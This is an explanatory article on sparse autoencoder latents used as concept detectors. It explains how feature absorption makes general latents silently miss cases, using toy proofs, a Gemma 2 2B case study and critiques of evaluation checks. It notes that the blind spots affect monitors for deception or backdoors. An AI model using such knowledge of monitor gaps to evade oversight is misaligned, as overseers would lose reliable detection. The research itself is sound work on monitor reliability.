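# Silent false negatives when sparse autoencoder latents are used as concept detectors

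## Dictionary latents and how they are used to detect concepts

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. Each part comes from one hidden unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. A researcher looks through the texts on which a latent is active, gives the latent a short label such as "Arabic script" or "harmful requests", and can then use it to detect that concept. The researcher concludes that the concept is present if the latent is active and absent if it is inactive.

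A latent sometimes stays at zero on a text that plainly contains its concept, and this zero looks the same as the zero on a text without the concept. This error is called a silent false negative. These errors matter most when detectors are meant to find rare and dangerous things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and reported latents related to deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code. Anyone who monitors a model with latents like these needs to know how reliably a zero means the concept is absent.

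### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

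Most work on dictionaries starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors rather than to single neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers in the vector, and the further the vector extends along that pattern, the more strongly the concept is present. The related superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works only if few concepts are active at a time. If both hypotheses hold, an activation vector is roughly a constant plus a short sum, in which each active concept adds its own direction multiplied by its strength. The vector for the word "short" might contain a direction for the word itself, another for "starts with S", and a handful more.

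It is an open question whether such directions are components of the model or a convenient description after the fact, and Bricken and colleagues declined to decide. A dictionary can be useful either way, but its latents are learned approximations, and an interesting label does not make a latent part of the model.

### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder receives an activation vector a and has to rebuild it from a small number of active latents. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, it does so in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

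f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of latent activations, â is the rebuilt vector, the W's are matrices of learned weights, and the b's are learned constants (biases). The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Each latent has one row of weights in the encoder, called its encoder direction. The network takes the dot product of this row with the activation vector and adds the latent's bias. If the dot product is 5.0 and the bias is −3.5, the latent fires with an activation of 1.5. If the dot product is 3.0, the total is below zero, so σ returns 0 and the latent is silent. The latent also has one column of weights in the decoder, called its decoder direction. The network multiplies this column by the latent's activation and adds the result to the rebuilt vector. The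 encoder direction therefore determines when the latent fires, while the decoder direction determines what it contributes. Because they are separate weights, the two can point in different directions.

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term measures how much the rebuilt vector differs from the original. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ, so every firing adds to the loss and the network learns to use few latents per token. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector. Without that factor, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match, without changing the reconstruction or which latents fire.

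The training uses no human labels, and the loss has no term for concepts. Nothing pushes a latent to fire on every harmful request if other latents can reconstruct some of those activations at a lower loss. Sparsity often yields latents that match human concepts, as people hope, but only as a by-product of training.

A dictionary's width is its total number of latents, and its L0, a measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents fired on the average token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. About 65% of the latents in that dictionary were dead, meaning that they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. Research dictionaries are usually smaller. For *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for dictionaries,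 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and they give 20 to 200 as the usual range of L0. They also point out that good reconstruction with few active latents does not guarantee insight, because a dictionary of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single latent each without giving any insight.

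Newer designs mostly change σ. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest. This is awkward for a detector, since a latent can be silent just because k others were larger. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses a dictionary trained for OpenAI's GPT-4o with TopK and k = 64, but replaces TopK with JumpReLU for classification so that each latent can be computed independently of the others.

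### From latent to detector

Latents are appealing as detectors because they don't require labeled data for each concept. Training a classifier for "deception" takes texts that someone has marked as deceptive or not, whereas a dictionary already contains thousands or millions of candidate detectors. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which tests several ways of finding concepts inside models, describes sparse units as potential "concept detectors" that need no additional supervision.

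Interpreting a latent starts with collecting the texts on which it fires. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their dictionaries over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded every activation. The choice of text affects how many latents fire. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, an average of 30% fired no more than 200 times in that sample, and 15% never fired. On a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from public web and research text that contained none of the chat conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model.

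Next, another language model generally writes a label for each latent, since there can be millions of them. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description of what the passages had in common. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. When they used only the passages with the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but did not cover the weaker activations. When they sampled evenly across all activation strengths, some labels became too broad to mean much.

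Labels from this process vary in quality. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes natural-language labels as sometimes vague and inconsistent, and proposes a structured format instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports labels generated for the most informative latent on each of many classification tasks. Some labels fitted the task, others were wrong, and some of the latents had no evident connection with it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had language-model agents propose competing explanations of a latent and test them on prompts written for the purpose. This gave better labels than a single pass over the examples.

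Then comes a threshold, the activation above which the latent counts as firing. Zero is the obvious choice, and the one in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores latents as yes-or-no classifiers. But weak activations are often off-topic. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, yet they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Among its barely active tokens the share was 25%, and where the activation exceeded 5 it was 98%. Similarly, the author of *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of forum notes on the Claude work, complains that a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", taken from the strongest examples, gives a false sense of security, since most of the latent's firings have nothing to do with the bridge. ("Feature" is the usual word for a latent in these papers, though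 some authors also use it for the concept.)

Raising the threshold removes many of these stray firings but may also discard correct ones. Lowering it brings the correct ones back, but the detector still misses any text that contains the concept if the latent's activation there is exactly zero.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, in the version Templeton's team reissued in 2026, treats "features not activating as a default condition" and firing as the case to explain. This is sensible for interpretation, since nearly every latent is silent on nearly every token. But someone using a latent as a detector also acts on its zeros. If a latent labelled "deception" does not fire on a transcript, the user would naturally conclude that the transcript contains no deception.

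### Counting hits and misses

Each of a detector's verdicts is a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative. Suppose we use a latent to detect a concept in 10,000 tokens, 500 of which contain the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 360 true positives | 40 false positives | 400 |
| Latent silent | 140 false negatives | 9,460 true negatives | 9,600 |
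| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 360 out of 400, or 0.90. Recall is the share of true cases that the latent fires on, here 360 out of 500, or 0.72. Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity, respectively. (In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.80.

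F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a latent with precision 0.72 and recall 0.90 would also score 0.80, though it would be much better for uses where a miss is worse than a false alarm. Accuracy is a worse guide, since the latent in the table is right on 98.2% of tokens but misses more than a quarter of the cases it is meant to detect. Spot-checking the silent tokens would also reveal little, because only 140 of the 9,600 are misses. A reviewer who read 100 silent tokens at random would expect to find one or two.

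### The dense linear probe

Counting a latent's misses requires an independent way to tell where the concept is present. For a property such as the first letter of a word, spelling provides this. But a latent may also miss a concept because the language model's activations never contained the information. To check for this, researchers compare latents with a dense linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the full activation vector using labelled examples, typically by logistic regression.

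A probe and a latent have nearly the same form: each multiplies the activation vector by a row of weights, adds a constant and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Training fits the probe's weights to separate examples with the concept from examples without it, but fits the latent's weights to reconstruct activations using few active latents. If the probe correctly classifies a token on which the latent is silent, the activation contained the information in linear form and the latent missed it. However, a probe needs labelled data and may find information that the language model never uses.

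Chanin and colleagues built such a comparison for first letters. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. They trained one probe per letter on 80% of the data and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The dictionaries came mostly from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large open collection for the Gemma 2 models. In one dictionary, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, and it reached an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for that property.

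### What the label leaves out

A researcher who saw only the words on which latent 6510 fired would see word after word beginning with S, and would reasonably label it "starts with S". Words beginning with S that the latent missed would not be among the examples, because the pipeline selects only examples on which the latent fired. This holds for any latent labeled from its activating texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for harmful requests. Even if every text that activates the latent is a harmful request, that does not show that it fires on all harmful requests.

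The same gap appears in the checks Templeton and colleagues made on individual latents. To test precision, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations per latent, and the strong activations all matched well. In the 2026 version, they write that recall was more difficult to test because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic test, they checked the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it fired strongly on each. This is reassuring, but only about one latent for a named landmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes another latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and does not fire on French.

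A latent's silence can also mean that its label is wrong. Templeton and colleagues found that a latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on a similar typo in ordinary English. They concluded that it detected errors in code, not typos in general. Whether silence counts as a miss therefore depends on the stated concept. When the silent cases form a sensible group, such as typos in prose, one can narrow the label so that they no longer count as misses. This does not work for latent 6510, which is silent on the word "short", because no sensible narrowing of "starts with S" excludes that word.

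The texts that activate a latent can support the claim that the labeled concept is usually present when the latent fires, but not the claim that the latent fires whenever the concept is present. People use labels as if both claims were supported, and a monitor or audit that treats an inactive latent as evidence that the concept is absent depends on the second claim. The user can see a zero when the concept is present for several reasons, including an unsuitable threshold, a narrow latent with a broad label, and feature absorption, in which a latent for a more specific concept fires in place of the general latent on some inputs.

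## How a specific latent silences a general one

Feature absorption involves two concepts, one of which implies the other. The word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. The activation vector at "short" contains both directions, but a dictionary can rebuild it with only a specific latent for the word, without the general latent one would expect to fire for the letter. The specific latent's decoder direction then includes the "starts with S" direction along with everything else about the word, and the general latent stays at zero. The rebuilt vector is just as accurate and the sparsity penalty is smaller, so training favours this arrangement.

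Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term, support this explanation with a short proof, experiments on artificial data, and a worked example from a real language model.

### Two concepts and two latents

In the proof, f1 and f2 are the directions of the parent and child concepts in activation space, and z1 and z2 are the activations of the general and specific latents. Both directions have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so f1·f1 = 1 and f1·f2 = 0. An input is the sum of the directions of the concepts it contains. Because the child never occurs without the parent, the only possible inputs are 0, f1, and f1 + f2.

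The dictionary uses ReLU and has no biases, so each activation is a dot product with negative values set to zero. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of such dictionaries with a single parameter δ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the parent's direction the specific latent has absorbed.

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | f1 − δf2 | f1 |
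| Specific latent | f2 | f2 + δf1 |

At δ = 0 there is no absorption, and each latent reads and writes exactly one concept. At δ = 1 absorption is complete.

Take the input f1 first, for example a word that starts with S but has no latent of its own:

z1 = (f1 − δf2)·f1 = 1

z2 = f2·f1 = 0

The rebuilt vector is 1 × f1, which is the input. Now take f1 + f2, which stands for the word "short":

z1 = (f1 − δf2)·(f1 + f2) = 1 − δ

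z2 = f2·(f1 + f2) = 1

rebuilt vector = (1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2

As δ grows, the general latent contributes less of the parent's direction and the specific latent contributes more by the same amount. On the input 0, both latents are inactive and the reconstruction is 0. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of δ, so the reconstruction term of the loss does not favor any of them.

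That leaves the sparsity term, which adds up the latent activations. Let p10 be the share of inputs with the parent alone and p11 the share with both concepts. An input with the parent alone costs 1, and an input with both costs (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ. The average cost is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

This falls steadily as δ rises, at a rate of p11, so any child that ever occurs gives training a reason to absorb. In their experiments, Chanin and colleagues let the parent appear on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. With those frequencies p11 is 0.05 and p10 is 0.20, and the cost falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. (The paper gives the formula. The two totals, and the recall figures below, are simple arithmetic from it.)

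Some dictionaries penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. The average number of active latents is 0.30 for any δ below 1, since both latents still fire on the child's inputs, and it drops to 0.25 only at δ = 1. Complete absorption therefore lowers this penalty, but partial absorption does not.

The assumption that the child never occurs alone matters here. If f2 appeared by itself, the specific latent would fire at 1 and write f2 + δf1. The reconstruction would then contain δf1, a piece of the parent that was not in the input, giving a squared error of δ². A hierarchy has no such inputs, so this error never arises.

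### The effect on recall

The general latent's precision is 1 for every δ, since it never fires without the parent. With a threshold of zero, its recall is also 1 while δ is below 1, because 1 − δ is positive. When δ reaches 1, the latent no longer fires on any of the child's inputs. It then detects the 20% of inputs that contain the parent alone and misses the 5% that contain both, so its recall is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

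The same reasoning works for any number of children. If fully absorbed children make up a share c of the parent's cases, the general latent misses exactly those cases, so its recall is 1 − c. Suppose 25% of tokens start with S, and three absorbed words account for 5%, 3% and 2% of all tokens. Then c is 10/25, or 0.4, and recall is 0.6, still with perfect precision. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the tokens beginning with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%, so c is 0.05.

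The share c depends on the texts as well as the dictionary. If the child from the toy example made up 90% of the parent's cases in another collection of texts, the general latent would have a recall of 0.1 there, even with unchanged weights. A recall figure measured on one mix of inputs therefore does not carry over to another.

A general latent can fire on every word that starts with S except a few because its encoder direction has a negative part. At full absorption this direction is f1 − f2, where f1 is the parent feature's direction and f2 is the child's, so the child's presence subtracts exactly what the parent's presence adds. The decoder direction is still f1, so comparing it with the true "starts with S" direction shows a perfect match and no sign of the exceptions.

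*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for when this is possible. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can separate a set of inputs from all the others only if the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet. A convex hull is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. In the two-concept model, the latent has to fire on f1 and stay silent on 0 and f1 + f2. A flat boundary can do this because f1 is not on the line between 0 and f1 + f2. With more children, each with its own perpendicular direction, the encoder can subtract all of them at once. This works for words because a token cannot be both "short" and "snake". If two absorbed children did occur together, both of their latents would add the parent's direction, and the reconstruction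 would contain it twice.

### What training arrives at

The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss within one family of dictionaries, but not that training produces absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders on artificial activations whose true concepts they had chosen. They placed four perpendicular concept directions in a space of 50 dimensions. One concept appeared on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million inputs.

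When the four concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each, and the encoder and decoder directions both matched the true ones. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rarer concepts appear only together with the common one, still on 5% of inputs overall. The new autoencoder showed complete absorption between these two concepts, with the same encoder and decoder pattern as in the proof at δ = 1. The latents for the other two concepts came out as before. Since this hierarchy was the only change, the result is good evidence that it caused the absorption.

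*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post from the same project, lists individual activations from a run with this set-up. On an input with only the parent concept, the general latent fired at 0.99. On an input with both concepts, the general latent was at 0 and the specific latent fired at 1.42.

The activation in the trained dictionary is 1.42, where the proof has 1, because the two treat decoder length differently. In the proof, the specific latent's decoder grows from length 1 to length √2 as it absorbs the parent, and the loss does not penalize this growth. Real dictionaries usually fix the decoder directions at length 1 or include their length in the penalty. The specific latent then counts as √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the average penalty is p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10. In the toy example, this penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27, instead of to 0.25, and it still falls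 at every step from δ = 0 to δ = 1. At δ = 1 the specific latent counts as √2, or about 1.41, which is very close to the activation in the trained dictionary. If the two directions are sides of a square, firing both latents covers two sides, while a single latent that points along f1 + f2 covers the shorter diagonal.

Absorption also appears in dictionaries without a penalty on activations. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK autoencoder, which may use an average of k latents per input, on 12 concepts with k = 2. The parent appeared on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the ten other concepts on 15% each. The average input therefore contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 concepts, slightly more than the two latents allowed. If one latent covers parent and child together, the average input needs only 1.90 latents. These averages are calculated here from their settings. The trained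 dictionary showed a clear absorption pattern. In this kind of dictionary, absorption improves reconstruction by leaving room for other latents.

The directions do not have to be perpendicular for this to happen. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also describes a run with ten concepts in nine dimensions, where the directions must overlap a little, and the same pattern appeared between parent and child.

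Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the latents of any optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy. These conditions imply that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another one is firing, unless the two have the same direction. Dorrell's example is "labrador" and "dog". Every labrador is a dog, so if a dictionary has separate latents for the two and each fires whenever its concept is present, the dictionary is unstable, and small changes to its weights will lower the loss. It becomes stable if the "dog" latent stops firing on labradors, because the two latents then never fire together.

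Dorrell checked the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 small, an older open model from OpenAI. On the kind of text the dictionary had been trained on, none of the 14 million pairs formed from about 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it, so no general latent reliably accompanied a specific one. The same dictionary did produce violations on French or German Wikipedia and on code. These were mostly hierarchical, meaning that one latent fired only when the other did. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, that they describe an ideal dictionary without any particular encoder, and that the tests covered only pairs and small groups of latents.

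*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a theorem that hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns at partial minima of the training loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another responds to the three remaining dog breeds, so the second latent misses Border Collies. If training can settle at a partial minimum, more careful training will not necessarily remove this kind of gap.

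### Partial absorption

In the experiments above, every concept had a fixed strength. In a real language model, the parent may be a little stronger in one context than in another. An absorbing latent cannot increase the parent without also increasing the child, because its decoder direction contains the two in a fixed ratio.

Chanin and colleagues repeated the hierarchical experiment with a parent feature whose strength varied around 1. The general latent now fired weakly on some of the child feature's inputs, which they call partial absorption. The table shows their sample activations.

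| Parent strength | Child strength | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

The two-concept model accounts for these numbers almost exactly. If the specific latent's decoder has length 1, an activation of 1.27 means that √(1 + δ²) = 1.27, so δ is about 0.78. The specific latent thus writes 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever the child is present. When the parent's true strength is 1.00, this leaves 0.22 for the general latent to add, and when it is 0.90 it leaves 0.12. When it is 0.75 the specific latent has already written slightly too much, and the general latent is at zero. (The paper has the activations but not this calculation, and the length of 1 is an assumption.)

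On the child's inputs, the general latent measures only how much the parent's strength exceeds 0.78. If that strength drops by a quarter, from 1.00 to 0.75, the latent goes from firing weakly to not firing at all. According to the encoder formula, the child's strength matters too. On an input f1 + t·f2, where t is the child's strength, the general latent's activation is 1 − δt, or zero if that is negative. With δ = 0.78, the activation is 0.22 when t = 1 and zero when t = 1.3. The general latent weakens as the specific concept gets stronger, even though the general concept is equally present.

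Whether weak firing counts as a miss depends on the detector's threshold. With a threshold of zero, the general latent in the table misses only the input where the parent has strength 0.75. At 0.2 it also misses the input with 0.90. At 0.5 it misses all three inputs that contain the child, while it still detects the parent on its own at 1.00. If the child makes up a fifth of the parent's cases, recall is then about 0.8, the same as under complete absorption. Raising the threshold to remove false alarms therefore also discards partially absorbed cases.

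Chanin and colleagues therefore describe two ways to count absorption. Their main measure counts it only if the general latent is completely silent, while a variant also allows weak firing up to a set limit. Karvonen and colleagues likewise include inputs where the general latents fire but supply less of the concept's direction than the activation contains. Chanin and colleagues prefer the strict version for judging whether a latent works as a classifier. That is reasonable for a detector with a threshold of zero, but at a higher threshold the strict count leaves out misses that absorption has caused.

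### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Outside spelling and taxonomy, one concept rarely implies another without exception. An insult, for example, might usually but not always come with hostility. Chanin and colleagues therefore also tested a child concept that appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%.

Absorption became weaker but did not disappear. The general latent fired at 1.00 when only the parent concept was present and at 0.67 when the child was present too. The specific latent fired at 1.05 when both were present and at 0.95 when the child was alone. The drop in the general latent suggests that the specific latent had absorbed about a third of the parent. It must then add roughly 0.3 of the parent to the reconstruction even when the child is alone. This causes a small error on these rare inputs but lowers the sparsity penalty on the common ones.

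How much a specific latent suppresses a general one depends on the sparsity penalty. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports an experiment in which the child concept implies its parent only 95% of the time. With a sparsity coefficient of 0.005, the general latent fired at 0.61 on inputs with both concepts. In a second autoencoder, trained with a coefficient of 0.02, the general latent was silent on these inputs and the specific latent fired at 1.40. The specific latent fired at 0.70 on the child alone. If its direction is an equal mix of parent and child, as the value of 1.40 suggests, the autoencoder was reconstructing a pure child as half child and half parent. With a strong enough penalty, such a child can silence the general latent as completely as a child that always implies its parent.

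Here, 95% of the child's cases include the parent. A much smaller share of the parent's cases included the child, but absorption can occur even when that share is low. A monitor for a broad concept is therefore likely to miss some cases wherever a narrower concept nearly always occurs with the broad one, even if the narrower concept is rare.

Correlated concepts can also distort a dictionary without absorption. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how, when a dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts in the data, the reconstruction term pushes a latent to mix in parts of related concepts. If a parent and its child share a single latent, the best direction for that latent lies somewhere between f1 and f1 + f2. Absorption differs in that each concept has its own latent and the sparsity term causes the distortion.

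### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

The effect seen in the toy results also occurs in real dictionaries. The main case study of Chanin and colleagues is latent 6510, the apparent "starts with S" detector in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They prompted the model with a series of words beginning with S and recorded which latents fired on each word. Latent 6510 fired on every word except "short". The activations still contained the information, since the dense linear probe classified "short" correctly and the model itself could name its first letter.

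On "short", a different latent fired, number 1085. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so its natural label would be "the word short". Its firing alone does not show whether it had taken over the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues compared the decoder direction of latent 1085 with the direction of the "starts with S" probe. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does when it is active, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as 6510 usually would. The rebuilt vector therefore contains the direction at about its usual strength, but almost none of it comes from 6510, the latent labelled for it.

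The low cosine also explains why the absorption is hard to notice. In the toy model, the absorbing latent consists of two equal parts, and its cosine with the parent's direction is 0.71. A latent for a real word carries much more, including the word's identity and probably its meaning, and the first letter is only a small part. Chanin and colleagues report that most absorbing latents they detected had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Someone reading the texts that activate latent 1085 would have no reason to add "starts with S" to its label.

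A matching direction does not prove that the model uses it, so two ablation experiments tested whether it does. An ablation sets a latent's activation to zero, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how the output changes. Here the output was the model's score for the correct first letter minus its average score for the other 25 letters. The experiments also added the dictionary's reconstruction error back in, so that only the ablated latent made a difference.

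Setting latent 1085, the latent for the word "short", to zero on that word lowered the score for S by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore passing through latent 1085.

Latent 1085 writes many things besides the letter, so this did not show which part of it was responsible. In the other experiment, they removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder by projection, which leaves everything else the latent writes unchanged. Ablating what remained no longer had a significant effect on the score. Of what the latent writes, the model needed only the part along the "starts with S" direction to give the first letter.

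Together, these observations show that the general latent is silent on a clear case, a specific latent fires instead, the specific latent contains the parent's direction, and the model relies on that part of it. A false negative alone establishes only the silence, so attributing it to absorption without the other checks is a guess, although often a plausible one. The case study does not show how training produced the pattern in this dictionary. The evidence for that comes from the toy model, where Chanin and colleagues could switch the hierarchy on and off.

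The "short" example covers one word and one letter. "A is for Absorption" reports the same kind of false negative for other letters and in other dictionaries, at rates that vary with width and L0, but it analyzes only "short" in this much detail.

### Absorption and feature splitting

Absorption resembles feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described earlier. In splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several latents in a larger one, each more specific. In both cases, a latent for a specific concept fires and a latent for the whole concept does not.

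Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Two latents matched the probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fired on tokens beginning with a lower-case l, such as "la" and "li", and latent 7657 on tokens beginning with a capital L, such as "LC" and "LIFT". Either latent alone is a poor detector for the letter. A classifier using both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one using only the better latent, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

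This kind of split causes little trouble. Both latents are only about the letter L, a reader can see the letter in the texts that activate each one, and together they cover the whole concept. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts splitting with absorption using two simplified models. In the splitting model, the new latents all keep the old latent's decoder direction and divide its inputs among themselves. In the absorption model, the general latent is off wherever the specific concept is present, and the specific latent writes the contributions of both concepts.

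Suvorikova and colleagues use a general latent's energy, the average of its squared activation, to measure how much of it has moved elsewhere. With the toy frequencies, the absorbed share of the energy is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, which equals the loss of recall because all activations have the same size. If absorption mainly affected inputs on which the general latent would have fired strongly, the absorbed share of energy would exceed the share of missed cases. They caution that these fractions hold for the few latents in the models, and that in a full dictionary all latents compete as possible counterparts.

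Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". As far as the loss is concerned, both replace overlapping concepts with categories that never occur together. For example, the "dog" latent becomes a latent for dogs of any breed that has no latent of its own. On this view, latent 6510 works as the training objective requires, and its label is wrong.

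This is convincing mathematically, but it does not help someone who needs a detector, because they would have to know the exceptions before writing them into the label. Someone who searches the labels for latents about the letter L will find both 7112 and 7657 and can combine them. The same search for S finds latent 6510 but not latent 1085, which is labelled as a word.

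## How often latents miss, and why the usual checks do not show it

People who train or download a dictionary rarely have a list of words like "short" to test each latent on. They usually measure how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, read the texts that activate a latent, score its label with another language model, and sometimes check whether its firings are correct. A latent that misses cases because of absorption can do well on all four checks. Finding its misses requires inputs on which it did not fire and independent evidence that the concept was present in them, and only a few studies have collected both.

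### Checks that an absorbed latent passes

Reconstruction error does not show absorption, because in the two-concept model it is zero with or without it. Researchers often compare dictionaries by plotting this error against L0, where absorption looks like an improvement because it lowers L0 at the same error.

Dictionaries that reconstruct activations better can also be worse at detecting concepts for other reasons. *SynthSAEBench* compares several dictionary designs on artificial activations whose true concepts are known. Matching pursuit dictionaries, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left over, rebuilt the activations best, but their latents were poor classifiers. Matryoshka dictionaries have nested groups of latents, each trained to rebuild the input on its own (the first 128, for example). Their latents were the best classifiers despite poor reconstruction.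 When the benchmark packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the matching pursuit dictionaries explained more of the variance in the activations, but their latents became worse classifiers.

A page of top-activating texts leaves out every input on which the latent is silent. Partially absorbed inputs probably won't appear there either, since the latent fires only weakly on them. The strongest examples are also the clearest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) split each latent's activation range into tenths and tested how easily a judge could tell texts in each tenth from texts that do not activate the latent, and the top tenth was the easiest.

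An automated interpretability score measures how well a label predicts when a latent fires. In a common version, called detection scoring, a language model receives the label and a mixture of texts and picks out those that fit the label. The score is high if its picks match the texts that activate the latent. In principle, an absorbed case lowers this score. If the label is "dogs" and the mixture contains a text about labradors that doesn't activate the latent, the model will pick that text, which counts as an error. But the test usually samples its non-activating texts at random, and few random texts mention labradors. If one text in 10,000 does and the test includes 50 non-activating texts, the chance that any of them mentions labradors is about 0.5%, so the latent could miss every labrador and its label could still get a perfect score.

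A label that is too broad can get a perfect score in the same way. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after the word "Hello". A label that omits the "Hello" is wrong about most occurrences of the name, but random test texts are unlikely to expose this. In an informal check, the team had language models turn the labels of some latents into regular expressions (exact search patterns), then compared the matches with the firings. For about half of these latents, the matches and firings agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 0.995. For the rest, the labels were too broad to varying degrees.

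The paper describes these labels as having high recall and low precision because it treats the label as the detector and the latent's firings as the truth. For someone using the latent to detect the labeled concept, the latent instead has high precision and low recall. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reviews how the major dictionary papers adapted these scores, describes a version that reports precision and recall separately. Its "explanation precision" is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate the latent. This is the latent's recall, so it would reveal absorption if the test contained enough affected tokens. The review also finds that differences in automated scores between dictionary designs are rarely statistically significant.

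Agreement between several such scores adds little evidence about misses. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* includes a method called intruder detection, in which a judge has to pick out the one text that does not activate a latent from several that do. Across 56 latents, the detection score correlated at 0.50 with the accuracy of human judges on this task and at 0.59 with the accuracy of language-model judges. These correlations suggest that the methods measure something in common. But a latent for dogs that does not activate on labradors would pass both tests, as long as none of the non-activating texts are about labradors.

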